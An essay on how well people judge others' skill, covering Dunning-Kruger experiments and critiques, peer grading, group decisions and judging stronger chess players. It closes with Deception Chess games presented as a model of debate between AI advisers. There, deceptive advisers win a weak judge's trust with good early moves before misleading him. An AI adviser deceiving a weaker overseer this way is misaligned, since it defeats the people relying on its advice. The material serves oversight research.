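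A research plan is even harder to check. The judge can't run it like a program, and the results may take years to arrive. Some parts may be easy to check, such as a calculation or a proof that a computer can verify. But whether the plan addresses the right problem is usually a matter of judgment, and the judge may be able to do little more than compare the target's view with the judge's own.

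## Experiments on how well people judge their own skill

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue that in many fields recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. Somebody who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing, and won't notice when other people break it either. People who do badly therefore have a "dual burden" of making mistakes and being unable to see them.

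This claim applies to other people's work as much as to one's own, but in most experiments on it, people judge themselves.

### Jokes, logic questions and card puzzles

In Kruger and Dunning's first study, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were. The researchers scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of a panel of professional comedians. The weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, meaning that only about 12 percent of the group did worse, but they placed their ability to recognise what's funny at the 58th. Comedians' opinions are an unreliable standard, though, and one of the eight who replied had tastes so unlike the others' that the researchers left those ratings out.

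In the second study, 45 students took a 20-question test of logical reasoning with definite answers, taken from a guide to the law school admission test. The weakest quarter, 11 students, scored at the 12th percentile and placed their test score at the 62nd. They got 9.6 questions right on average and thought they had got 14.2. The strongest quarter got 16.9 right and thought they had got 14.0. The weakest and strongest students therefore gave almost the same estimate. Perhaps the weak students couldn't see their mistakes, but it's also possible that hardly any of the students had much idea how they had done.

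Kruger and Dunning's fourth study tested whether lack of skill causes the overestimation. They gave 140 students ten puzzles, each with four cards and a rule. In one, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver has to pick the cards that could break the rule, which are A and 4. After the students estimated their scores, a random half spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their scores again.

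The weakest quarter of students had solved an average of 0.3 of the ten puzzles. The 19 of them who got the lesson lowered their average estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the 18 who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students.

The lesson was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that learning to solve a puzzle helps people see that they had got it wrong. But all ten puzzles depend on the same principle, so the lesson worked almost like an answer key. The experiment doesn't show that missing knowledge is the main reason weak students overrate themselves on an ordinary exam, which covers many different things.

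Kruger and Dunning don't expect unskilled people to overrate themselves in every field. A basketball coach may understand the game very well and know that he can't dunk. Most people also know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. People overrate themselves only if they know enough to come up with an answer that seems right to them.

### How luck can produce the same pattern

Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone knew their own skill perfectly. Suppose four students take a 20-question test. Two usually get 8 right and two usually get 12, but luck on the day adds or subtracts 2. Each student's estimate is their usual score.

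| Student | Usual score | Luck | Actual score | Estimate | Error | Error if everyone adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 6 | 8 | +2 | +4 |
| B | 8 | +2 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 12 | −2 | 10 | 12 | +2 | +4 |
| D | 12 | +2 | 14 | 12 | −2 | 0 |

When luck affects test scores, the lowest scorer can seem overconfident and the highest scorer too modest, even if both know their own skill perfectly. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. On a second test, the lowest scorer will probably have better luck and score closer to the average without having learned anything.

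Kruger and Dunning had already argued that regression alone would make the strongest students as wrong as the weakest, whereas the weakest were much further off. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, answer that people also tend to think they are better than average. The last column of the table combines the two effects. If everyone adds 2 to their estimate, the lowest scorer is 4 too high and the highest scorer is exactly right. When Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment and statistically removed either regression or the general optimism, the weak and the strong were equally far off.

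Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, set out the problem in symbols. A test score is skill plus luck, and someone's estimate is skill plus overconfidence. Subtracting the first from the second gives

overestimation = overconfidence − luck.

Bad luck therefore lowers the score and raises the overestimation by the same amount. If overconfidence is unrelated to skill and luck accounts for half the variance in scores, each extra mark will seem to go with half a mark less overestimation, as it does for the four students in the table.

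The remedy is to measure skill with something that luck on the test can't affect. Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks before an exam. Students whose predictions came within a quarter of a point could win a €20 voucher. For the 67 students with complete records, the researchers used first-year grades to estimate what each student should get in the exam, and compared overestimation with that estimate instead of the actual grade. Each extra grade point went with 0.77 points less overestimation before this correction and 0.60 points less after it, so luck explained some of the pattern but most of it remained. On the corrected figures, a student whose skill was worth a 5 would predict about 6.5, and one whose skill was worth an 8 would predict about 7.7.

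Krueger and Mueller had also used a second test to measure skill, and found no such effect. But as Feld and colleagues point out, scores on the two versions of Krueger and Mueller's difficult test correlated at only 0.17. Such a poor measure of skill could easily hide a real effect.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, found in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) that the pattern also holds outside the laboratory. They asked 124 students to estimate their scores on a psychology exam they had just finished. The weakest quarter averaged 22.2 points out of 40 but thought they had scored 30.4. Correcting for luck, which the researchers estimated using a second exam, reduced the overestimate by little more than a point. At a debating tournament, the weakest quarter thought they had won nearly 59 percent of their debates but had won 22 percent.

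Feld and colleagues reject this correction because it uses one score both to measure skill and to calculate the error. But Ehrlinger and colleagues applied the correction to the relation between students' estimates and their scores, which uses each score only once, so the objection seems mistaken.

### Why weak performers overrate themselves

So luck on the test explains only part of the pattern. The rest could have a simpler cause than an inability to see one's own mistakes. In the psychology exam, the strongest and weakest quarters differed by 12.6 points in their scores but only 2.5 points in their estimates. If everyone guesses about 31, the weakest students will overestimate their scores the most, even if they are no worse at guessing than the others.

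Guessing near the average can be sensible. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, give the example of a first-time darts player who misses three throws. The player has some reason to expect to be below average, but little proof of being hopeless. When they gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States, the weakest quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the strongest at the 70th. They then simulated people who guess somewhere between their true level and the average, and who all add a few points out of optimism. The simulation matched the trend in the real estimates almost exactly. This shows that the pattern can arise even if weak performers are no worse at spotting their mistakes, though it doesn't rule out that they are.

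The difficulty of the task also affects how accurately people judge themselves. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), whose experiments Ehrlinger and colleagues describe, gave people easy or hard trivia questions and word games and asked how they ranked against others. Nearly everyone thought they had done well after an easy task and badly after a hard one, so the weakest performers were the most wrong on easy tasks and the strongest were the most wrong on hard ones. Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that the weakest students solved only 3 percent of the card puzzles and still overrated themselves. But these estimates depend on how hard a task seems, and the card puzzles may seem easy to someone who misunderstands them.

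Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested for a different sign of poor insight, whether less intelligent people's estimates of their own intelligence are further off even after allowing for regression. According to Hiller's (2023) *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, they found equally large errors at every level of measured intelligence. Hiller objects that this result may depend on how they converted people's answers into IQ points. They used equal steps, but IQ follows a bell curve, so moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th adds about 16. The choice of scale can therefore change how large the errors look at the extremes.

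McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation more directly in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022). They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that asked them to choose which of two pieces completed a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, people also rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated their overall score and rank. The weaker solvers overrated themselves more, even though skill and error in self-assessment were measured on separate puzzles.

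The weaker solvers were also worse at telling which of their answers were right, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But they were less confident than the strong solvers, and they used the information they had equally well. The researchers estimated that nearly all of the overestimation came from the low scores themselves, and concluded that the dual-burden explanation is wrong.

That conclusion may be too strong. Overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so low scores necessarily account for much of it. People's ability to judge their own answers also correlated with their performance at 0.66, which makes the two hard to separate. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) came to a different conclusion in two studies of logic and grammar, each with more than 3,500 people. According to Dunning's *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), they compared several computational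 models of how people estimate their scores, and the best one assumed that poor performers are worse at judging whether their answers are right. Both teams found this weakness, but they disagree about whether it causes the overestimation.

Dunning adds that the misjudgments are real whatever causes them. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test, but only three of them realised it at the time, and only 17 did even after watching themselves on video.

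### Chess players who know their rating

Tournament chess players have far better information about their skill than students leaving an exam, because their Elo ratings are public and change with their results. Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players in 22 countries, who had been playing in tournaments for nearly 19 years on average. The average player claimed to be 89 points stronger than their rating showed. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about 5 points in 8 games. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were about right.

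According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60 percent of the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high. Some may have been right, since a rating lags behind a player who is improving fast. But a year later, only 11.3 percent of the overconfident players had reached the strength they claimed. Luck can't easily explain the 89 points either, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over thousands of players. It could explain part of the gap between weak and strong players, though, since some low ratings are partly due to bad luck.

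*Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study in which chess and poker players also overestimated how well they would do in an upcoming tournament. The weaker players overestimated by more.

The chess survey certainly shows the same pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* presents it as a clear illustration. But the survey is weak evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation of the pattern, because a club player can look up his rating to learn how strong he is, even if he can't recognise a good move. These players knew their ratings and still thought they were better than that. Wishful thinking, or remembering their best games too fondly, seems a likelier reason than an inability to tell good moves from bad.

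### From judging oneself to judging others

Wishful thinking about oneself matters less when people judge someone else. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, found that people who did badly on a test of visual puns overrated themselves less when the task seemed to have little to do with them personally. A patient's pride doesn't depend on a surgeon's skill, but a patient facing an operation may badly want to believe that the surgeon is good.

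The objection about luck also applies differently when students grade each other's tests, because one test measures the grader's skill and another gives the classmate's score. Bad luck on the grader's own test can't make the grader look wrong about the classmate. People still guess near the average when they judge others, which makes excellence hard to see. A judge who gives every classmate 14 out of 20 will overrate the weakest and underrate the best.

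People who overrate their own skill don't necessarily underrate people who are more skilled. A club chess player who overestimates their rating by 100 points can still know that a grandmaster is far stronger.

In both the card puzzles and the experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, less skilled people were worse at telling which of their own answers were right. This finding is more relevant to judging others, because someone who can't spot a mistake in his own work will probably miss the same mistake in another person's. To test this, researchers have to give people someone else's answers to grade, as Kruger and Dunning did when they had students mark their classmates' grammar tests.

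## Experiments on grading other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning expected weak students to have as much trouble recognizing other people's mistakes as recognizing their own. They tested this in 1999 by asking students to grade their classmates' answers.

### Marking classmates' grammar tests

Eighty-four Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The average score was 13.3. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the weakest 17 students, who had averaged 9.2, and the strongest 19, who had averaged 16.4. Each received five classmates' tests and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right. The graders knew that the scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's.

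The grades the weak students gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the strong students. If scores follow a bell curve, a grader with a correlation of 0.37 puts two randomly chosen tests in the right order about 62 percent of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.66 does so about 73 percent of the time. The weak students still did better than guessing. Seventeen people guessing independently would average a correlation of 0.37 or more only about once in a thousand tries.

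The weak students had some idea which tests were better, but their marks were less accurate than their rankings. Across the five tests, their errors added up to 17.4 marks, or about 3.5 per test, compared with 9.2, or about 1.8 per test, for the strong students. Judging from the averages of the weakest and strongest students, someone who gave every test 13 without reading the answers would have been off by a total of roughly 10 marks. That is more accurate than the weak students' marks and only slightly less accurate than the strong students'.

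The weak students still graded much more accurately than they would have by giving credit only for answers that matched their own. If errors were independent, a grader who got 9.2 questions right and used that rule would give credit for only about 7 answers on an average classmate's test, and would be more than 30 marks off over five tests. Either these students shared many of their classmates' mistakes, or they gave credit for some answers they hadn't chosen themselves. The second would be sensible, since a student unsure between two rewordings has little reason to mark a classmate wrong for picking the other one.

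After grading, the students re-rated their own tests. The strong students raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the true figure of 89. Kruger and Dunning think these students had assumed their classmates knew as much as they did until they saw the other tests. The weak students had just read several tests better than their own, but their estimate rose from the 61st percentile to the 65th, further from the true figure of 10.

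Nobody in this experiment re-rated themselves without grading first, so the strong students might have changed their estimates just because they were asked again. That is unlikely, because in the card-puzzle study the strongest students who got no lesson didn't change their estimates when asked again.

The two correlations differ by 0.29, but with only 36 graders and five tests each, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to nearly 0.6. The researchers also did not assign grammatical skill at random, as they did with the lesson on card puzzles, and students who are good at grammar may also be more careful graders.

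The results are also hard to use as evidence about judging people more skilled than oneself. Nearly all the classmates were better than the weak graders and worse than the strong ones, and the published averages combine the graders' errors on excellent tests with their errors on bad ones.

### Recognising a perfect score

Dunning describes his later work with the psychologist Jeremy Cone in a 2014 interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. People took a test of logical reasoning, then estimated how many answers were right on each test completed by other students, whose scores ranged from terrible to perfect.

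The judges could tell when a student had got only 4 questions out of 20 right, but they thought that a student with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made them no more accurate. According to Dunning, people agreed on who the poor performers were but not on the top performers.

Dunning's explanation is that judges take a correct answer for a mistake when it differs from their own. The figures fit this explanation well. In the simple model of grading by comparison, a judge who answers about 60 to 65 percent of questions correctly gives a perfect test 12 or 13 marks out of 20, and a test with 4 right answers about 4. The students who took Kruger and Dunning's logic test in 1999 averaged 12.9 out of 20, so judges of similar ability would make almost exactly the reported error.

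Guessing near the average can't explain both results by itself. If judges moved every estimate halfway towards 13, they would say that the student with 4 right answers had 8 or 9. Their accuracy about the worst students is therefore evidence that the judges were comparing answers.

The $50 offer makes it unlikely that the judges weren't trying, but they may still have been able to do better. A judge who knew that only 12 of their own 20 answers were right could reason that a perfect test would match theirs on about 12 questions. A judge who saw 12 matches should therefore estimate a score well above 12, though it would be rash to assume a perfect one, because perfect scores are rare and some matches may be shared mistakes. So part of the error probably comes from judges trusting their own answers too much, and telling them their own scores before they grade would show how large that part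 is.

Dunning says that judges see the perfect student as merely average. Judges did give that student an average mark, but they may still have ranked the student above average. Their disagreement about who was best is stronger evidence of a problem with ranking, though chance alone would cause some disagreement on a 20-question test.

These results are hard to assess because the interview gives no sample sizes and no indication of how much the estimates varied between judges. The fullest published account is a review chapter, Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, which argues that most people fail to recognise genius in others because their own expertise is flawed. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) still lists a paper devoted to the subject, "The Cassandra quandary", as in preparation and includes no publication with Cone. The figure of 12 or 13 is plausible, and simple arithmetic would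 predict something like it, but it should count as preliminary until the full data are available.

The chapter also warns that organisations may be misled by the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea. Suppose each member of a committee has a 40 percent chance of choosing the better of two proposals, because the other is more attractive to people who don't quite understand the problem. If members vote independently, the majority will be right about 27 percent of the time with nine members and about 2 percent with 101.

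### What the graders had to work with

Both experiments used 20-question tests and asked students to judge other students. The differences in skill were smaller than many in everyday life. Even the weakest quarter of the grammar students got nearly half the questions right, whereas most patients could answer hardly any questions on a surgeon's exam. A larger gap might make it easier to notice that the other person is better, but harder to follow what that person is doing.

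The graders also had little information to go on. A multiple-choice test shows which option somebody chose but not why. A student who believes that "between you and I" is correct will mark "between you and me" as a mistake, but may change her mind once someone explains that "between" takes the same pronoun form as "to" or "for". The graders couldn't ask for such an explanation, and nobody told them whether the same person's earlier answers were right.

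These experiments therefore show how well people judge answers from others of similar ability when they cannot ask for an explanation. In studies of groups, members can ask each other to explain, which removes the second restriction.

### How a right answer wins over a group

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out when discussion should help in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (1986). They call an answer demonstrable if somebody who has it can show the others that it is right. This requires that:

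- the group agrees on a system for deciding what counts as correct, such as arithmetic or the rules of grammar;
- the group has enough information to solve the problem;
- members who don't have the right answer know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it;
- the member who has it is able and willing to explain it, and has time to do so.

Mathematics problems usually meet all of these conditions, and Laughlin and Ellis found that one member with the right answer was generally enough for the group to adopt it. On less demonstrable problems, such as vocabulary questions, the right answer typically needs at least two supporters. On matters of taste or opinion, groups tend to follow the majority.

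A group's success depends heavily on how well its members recognise a correct answer, even when their ability to solve the problem stays the same. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem alone. If one solver can convince the rest, the group will succeed 83 percent of the time. If it takes two solvers, the figure falls to 47 percent, and if it takes a majority of three, it falls to 16 percent.

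The condition that the others can recognise the right answer raises a version of the question Socrates asked about doctors. Laughlin and Ellis found that people can often recognise an answer they failed to find themselves, provided somebody explains it to them. But the members of such a group all know the basic mathematics, so the person with the answer has to explain only the one step the others missed.

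A group might also do well by identifying its best member and following that person. *Member variation, recognition of expertise, and group performance* (Libby, Trotman and Zimmer, 1987) studied this with bank loan officers who predicted which companies would go bankrupt. How much a group gained from discussion, compared with combining its members' separate predictions, depended on how much the members differed in skill and how well the group recognised who was skilled. Identifying the best member helps only if members differ in skill, and a group loses a lot if it fails to notice that one member is far better than the rest.

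Groups sometimes use poor cues to judge which members are skilled. In *An input-process-output analysis of influence and performance in problem-solving groups*, Littlepage, Schmidt and colleagues (1995) found that a member's reputation for expertise depended partly on how much that person talked and how confident they seemed.

In *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (Bonner, Baumann and Dalal, 2002), groups of three played Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. Some groups learned how well each member had done when playing alone, and these groups relied more on their best player. The groups without this information also performed about as well as the best of three people playing separately. Mastermind is highly demonstrable, since anyone can check whether a proposed code fits the feedback so far. On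 such tasks, a group can follow the best reasoning without knowing which member is most skilled.

### Unequal partners with equal influence

In other tasks, people cannot demonstrate that their answer is correct. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a pattern that differed slightly from the rest. A partner who saw the odd pattern could say "I'm fairly sure it was the second one" but could not give an argument for it.

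*A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that pairs did better than their better member only if the weaker partner's sensitivity, a measure of how faint a difference someone can detect, was at least about 40% of the stronger partner's. Below that, pairs did worse than their better member alone.

Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which partners who disagree go with whoever is more confident. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the sensitivity of the pair is

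(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If a pair's sensitivity is the sum of the partners' sensitivities divided by √2, it exceeds the better partner's only when the weaker partner has more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the better partner's sensitivity. Suppose one partner is right 84 percent of the time alone, and the other, with a fifth of that sensitivity, is right 58 percent of the time. The pair will be right about 80 percent of the time, so the better partner does worse by cooperating. The weaker partner's confidence causes the loss, because people judge how clear an impression is by their own standards, and somebody with poor eyesight can feel as sure about a vague impression as a sharp-eyed partner feels about a clear one. A pair that discounted the weaker partner's confidence correctly would be right about 85 percent of the time.

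The researchers then made partners unequal by adding visual noise to what one of them saw. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that these pairs lost their advantage, even when the noise always affected the same person, whose answers were therefore consistently poor. Pairs kept their advantage when they expressed their confidence through a nonverbal system that the experimenters supplied, instead of talking freely. But *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* found that partners of similar ability, who saw identical images, benefited reliably from talking and benefited less when they also used the nonverbal system.

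In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found that people gave a partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, whatever the real difference in ability. They called this the equality bias. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China did a similar visual task, and the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to the partner's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. The bias persisted when people could earn money for being right together. It also persisted when the researchers showed them how much better one partner was, which suggests that not knowing about the difference doesn't fully explain the bias.

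A simple example shows how much accuracy two partners can lose by not deferring to the better one. Suppose one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, independently, and neither can tell which of their own answers are right. They will disagree on 44 percent of questions, and the better partner will be right in nearly three-quarters of those disagreements. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, they'll be right 70 percent of the time overall, compared with 80 percent if they always follow the better partner.

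The equality bias is a different failure from the one in Dunning and Cone's experiment, where judges who gave a perfect test 12 marks didn't know how good the other student was. The people in Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiment saw the scores and still deferred too little to the better partner or too much to the worse one. So telling people who is more competent doesn't guarantee that they'll act on it, though the Mastermind players did.

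Social motives may explain the difference. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a difficult decision. The review also notes that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability that confidence might otherwise reveal. If these explanations are right, the bias should be weaker when a judge grades a stranger's test in private and has nobody to offend.

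According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), a press release from University College London, the equality bias "appears to be a universal human trait". Three countries and one kind of visual task are thin support for that claim. Bahrami gives the example of housemates who all get an equal say in choosing an energy supplier, although one of them understands money far better. But that housemate could show the others how the yearly costs of two tariffs compare, while someone who has glimpsed a faint pattern for a fraction of a second has no such evidence to show.

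## Judging stronger players in chess and Go

Chess and Go are good settings for studying how well people judge players better than themselves, because game results measure skill even in programs far stronger than any human. Few researchers have studied this, though, so much of the evidence comes from informal trials, forecasts and spectators' reactions.

### How Elo ratings work

The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. When a player rated A meets an opponent rated B, the player's expected score is

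1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Suppose a player rated 1,600 plays ten games against opponents rated 1,800. The player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24 points per game, for a total of 2.4 points. If the player scores 5 points instead, a common version of the rule raises the rating by 20 for every point above expectation, so the new rating is 1,600 + 20 × 2.6 = 1,652.

The same approach can rate a newcomer who plays opponents with known ratings. FIDE, the international chess federation, publishes a table for this. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a player who scores 75 percent has performed 193 points above the opponents' average. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested how well language models play, used game results to calculate a rating of −122 for a program that picks its moves at random.

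Ratings can extend far beyond human ability because nobody has to understand the moves to calculate them. The best humans are rated around 2,800, a level that only four players had ever reached by early 2009, according to *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017). Suppose one program scores 75 percent against them, a second scores 75 percent against the first, and so on up to a fourth. In the Elo formula, 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, and the odds multiply at each step. The fourth program would therefore have odds of 81 to 1 against the humans and a rating of about 3,560, even if it had never played a human.

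This works only if strength is roughly consistent from one opponent to the next. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains this condition. If one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, then the first should usually beat the third. This is mostly true of chess, though it didn't have to be. A program with an odd weakness that only humans knew how to exploit would be an exception, and a rating based only on games against other programs wouldn't reveal that weakness.

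Ratings also take many games to become precise. If two equally strong players play ten games without draws, the estimate of their rating difference has a margin of error of about 215 points either way. After 100 games, the margin is still about 70 points.

### How much a single game reveals

A judge who watches one game has to rely mainly on the quality of the moves. Chess engines, which are programs that analyse positions, can measure this by evaluating the position before and after each move. A drop in the evaluation, measured in hundredths of a pawn, shows how much the move worsened the player's position.

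*Guess the Elo*, a project by Soergel, Chnaras and Song for the Erdős Institute, used such measures to predict the ratings of tournament players. It started with more than a million games by players rated between 1,000 and 2,830. It also allowed for the same mistake mattering more in some positions than in others. Falling from seven pawns ahead to five reduces winning chances by about 4 percentage points, while falling from two pawns ahead to level reduces them by about 27.

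Even so, a single game gave very little information about a player's rating. The best model explained only 16 percent of the variation in ratings, and its typical error was 257 points, compared with 281 for guessing the average rating for everybody. When the researchers averaged the measures over ten games per player, their models explained 41 to 49 percent of the variation.

If luck that varied independently from game to game were the only problem, a ten-game average should have explained about 66 percent. Something that persists across games must also make measured accuracy differ from strength. One likely reason is that strong players usually face strong opponents, who give them harder problems.

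*Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) trained a neural network to estimate players' ratings from their moves and the time they took over them. In one very fast game between players rated 2,922 and 3,163, the network's estimates were 1,459 and 1,460. Its training data included few games by players this strong, and it in effect defaulted to the average rating in the data, around 1,500, as people often do when they judge others.

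Very strong chess players are rare. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* reports that FIDE's January 2009 list had 21,079 players rated above 2,200 but only 32 above 2,700. A judge who knows how rare the best players are and has little evidence about an anonymous game should hesitate to attribute it to one of them.

A person who guesses ratings badly from one game may have too little information. Engines have trouble too, even though they are much stronger than the players they assess. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes using engine measures of move quality in ratings so that they settle sooner. That may help rate humans, but it depends on having a stronger player to judge the moves.

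No published experiment seems to have compared how accurately players of different strengths guess ratings from the same games. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Players rated from 1,000 to 2,500 could watch anonymous games without an engine and say which of the two players was stronger. The results would show whether a player rated 1,200 can tell a 1,500 from a 1,900 but not a 2,300 from a 2,700, and how well a grandmaster does on the same pairs.

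### Is there a level beyond which everyone looks alike?

In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky claims that people "can't discriminate between levels too far above" their own. His wild guess for the threshold is about one standard deviation above the judge, beyond which everyone may start to seem alike. In the games that Soergel and colleagues used, one standard deviation was about 280 rating points. If the guess held for chess, a player rated 1,600 would have trouble telling a player rated 1,900 from a grandmaster by watching them play.

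The essay's anecdotes are mixed. Someone once earnestly told Yudkowsky that he was really bright and ought to go to college, apparently able to see only that he was above average. But a friend who had worked on a problem with the mathematician John Conway had little trouble judging Conway the more naturally gifted of the two.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* turns the claim into a story. A small-town club player, Mr. Humman, gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. A neighbour points out that he would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance. Humman loses, but he thinks the game was undecided until he lost his last rook, and he blames luck. He never notices that the master was holding back to prolong the game. Real club players also overrate themselves, though usually by much less. The story illustrates the claim well but is not evidence for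 it. In addition, the neighbour judges Humman's chances correctly by looking up a rating.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, collected judgments that could help test the claim. They invented over a hundred variants of tic-tac-toe, had 302 people play some of them for the first time, and asked each player where the opponent would rank among 100 other beginners. They also showed videos of the matches to another 314 people, who rated the skill of both players. Collins and colleagues did not report how accurate either group's judgments were.

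Ratings based on one match may well have been unreliable. The watchers also rated how much fun each game was, and when the researchers split the watchers into two random halves, one half's average fun ratings explained only 7 percent of the variation in the other's. The watchers agreed more about which side was likely to win. They could answer as soon as they liked, so some may not have thought very hard. Since everyone was a beginner, the experiment couldn't have shown how people judge a player far above them.

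In another part of the study, the watchers marked where they thought a player should move next. Their choices resembled those of a model that looks one move ahead more than those of a model that looks about five moves ahead. The second model's choices often seem wrong to a beginner, so a beginner who judged an expert by comparing the expert's moves with their own would count some of the expert's best moves as mistakes.

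People can nevertheless admire moves that they would probably not have found. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that users of the website Lichess had marked as brilliant in their notes on games. They trained a neural network to tell these moves from others, using analysis from an extremely strong engine and from Maia, an engine that imitates a human player rated about 1,900.

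The network was right 79 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. A simpler model that used only the strong engine's rating of each move was right 61 percent of the time. Zaidi and Guerzhoy then changed the data so that Maia rated every move as hopeless, while the strong engine's ratings stayed the same. The network then gave the moves a slightly higher probability of being brilliant. So the moves people call brilliant tend to be good ones whose point a decent player would miss.

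The effect was small, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it describes the network's behaviour, which only approximates people's. It also does not show that the users recognised the moves unaided. They wrote their notes with the whole game in front of them, and may have been guided by an engine's evaluation or a famous player's name. Admiring a queen sacrifice after seeing it lead to checkmate six moves later takes much less skill than deciding on the spot whether it is sound.

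### Two games of Deception Chess

Players who take advice during a game have to decide on the spot whether to follow it. In 2023, a group of volunteers played two games of Deception Chess, in which a weak player faces a computer opponent with help from three stronger players. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The game tests whether a weaker judge can work out whom to believe, as a debate between AI advisers does.

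In the first game, the player's strength was equivalent to a rating of very roughly 800 or 900. The advisers were rated about 1,500 or 1,600, and the organiser estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. An unaided player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 percent of the available points, but this player, who had advisers, won the game.

The player won without working out which adviser was honest. Afterwards, he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. That adviser had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain his trust. At one point, the honest adviser recommended an active queen move, and the deceptive adviser warned that it might be a plot. The player chose a quieter move, which an engine later rated as the best available, so the deceptive adviser had given better advice than the honest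 one.

Later, the honest adviser found a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but everybody was suspicious of it and the player chose another move. The player won anyway, after the computer made several bad mistakes. The other deceptive adviser, who thought the player barely trusted him by then, kept recommending a king move that looked terrible to everyone. He felt he couldn't withdraw it, because an honest adviser wouldn't give up a good move just because others disliked it.

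The player in the second game was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900 on Chess.com. He misread the notation and sometimes played a different move from the one they suggested. On move 22, a deceptive adviser told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook at once. The computer took his queen, and his position was soon lost.

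Yet this player judged his advisers better than the winner had. He was sure the one who recommended the capture was lying. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but once told, he correctly named the other with 90 percent confidence. Liars also give good advice when it suits them, so a beginner who has identified one still doesn't know which move to play. And a player who has seconds to decide may follow the advice of someone he distrusts.

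The organiser was worried that deception seemed to work better when the gap in skill was wider. The advisers in the second game could hardly discuss concrete lines of play with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to show that he was right. This fits Laughlin and Ellis's finding that a correct answer wins over a group only if the others know enough to recognise it. But two games can't establish that a wider gap helps deception, particularly when the loser was also short of time and struggling with the notation.

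Winning is also a poor measure of how well a player judged the advice. The first player would have won with good luck and a weak opponent, and a perfect judge of character could lose by misreading one move. Recording the player's confidence in each adviser after every move, over many more games, would be more useful.

### Telling two engines apart

It would help to know first how well players can choose between two honest advisers. One proposed experiment would measure this, but nobody seems to have run it. A player takes advice from one chess engine at a time, playing enough games with each to rate the partnership. The player then gets advice from two engines at once, without knowing which is stronger.

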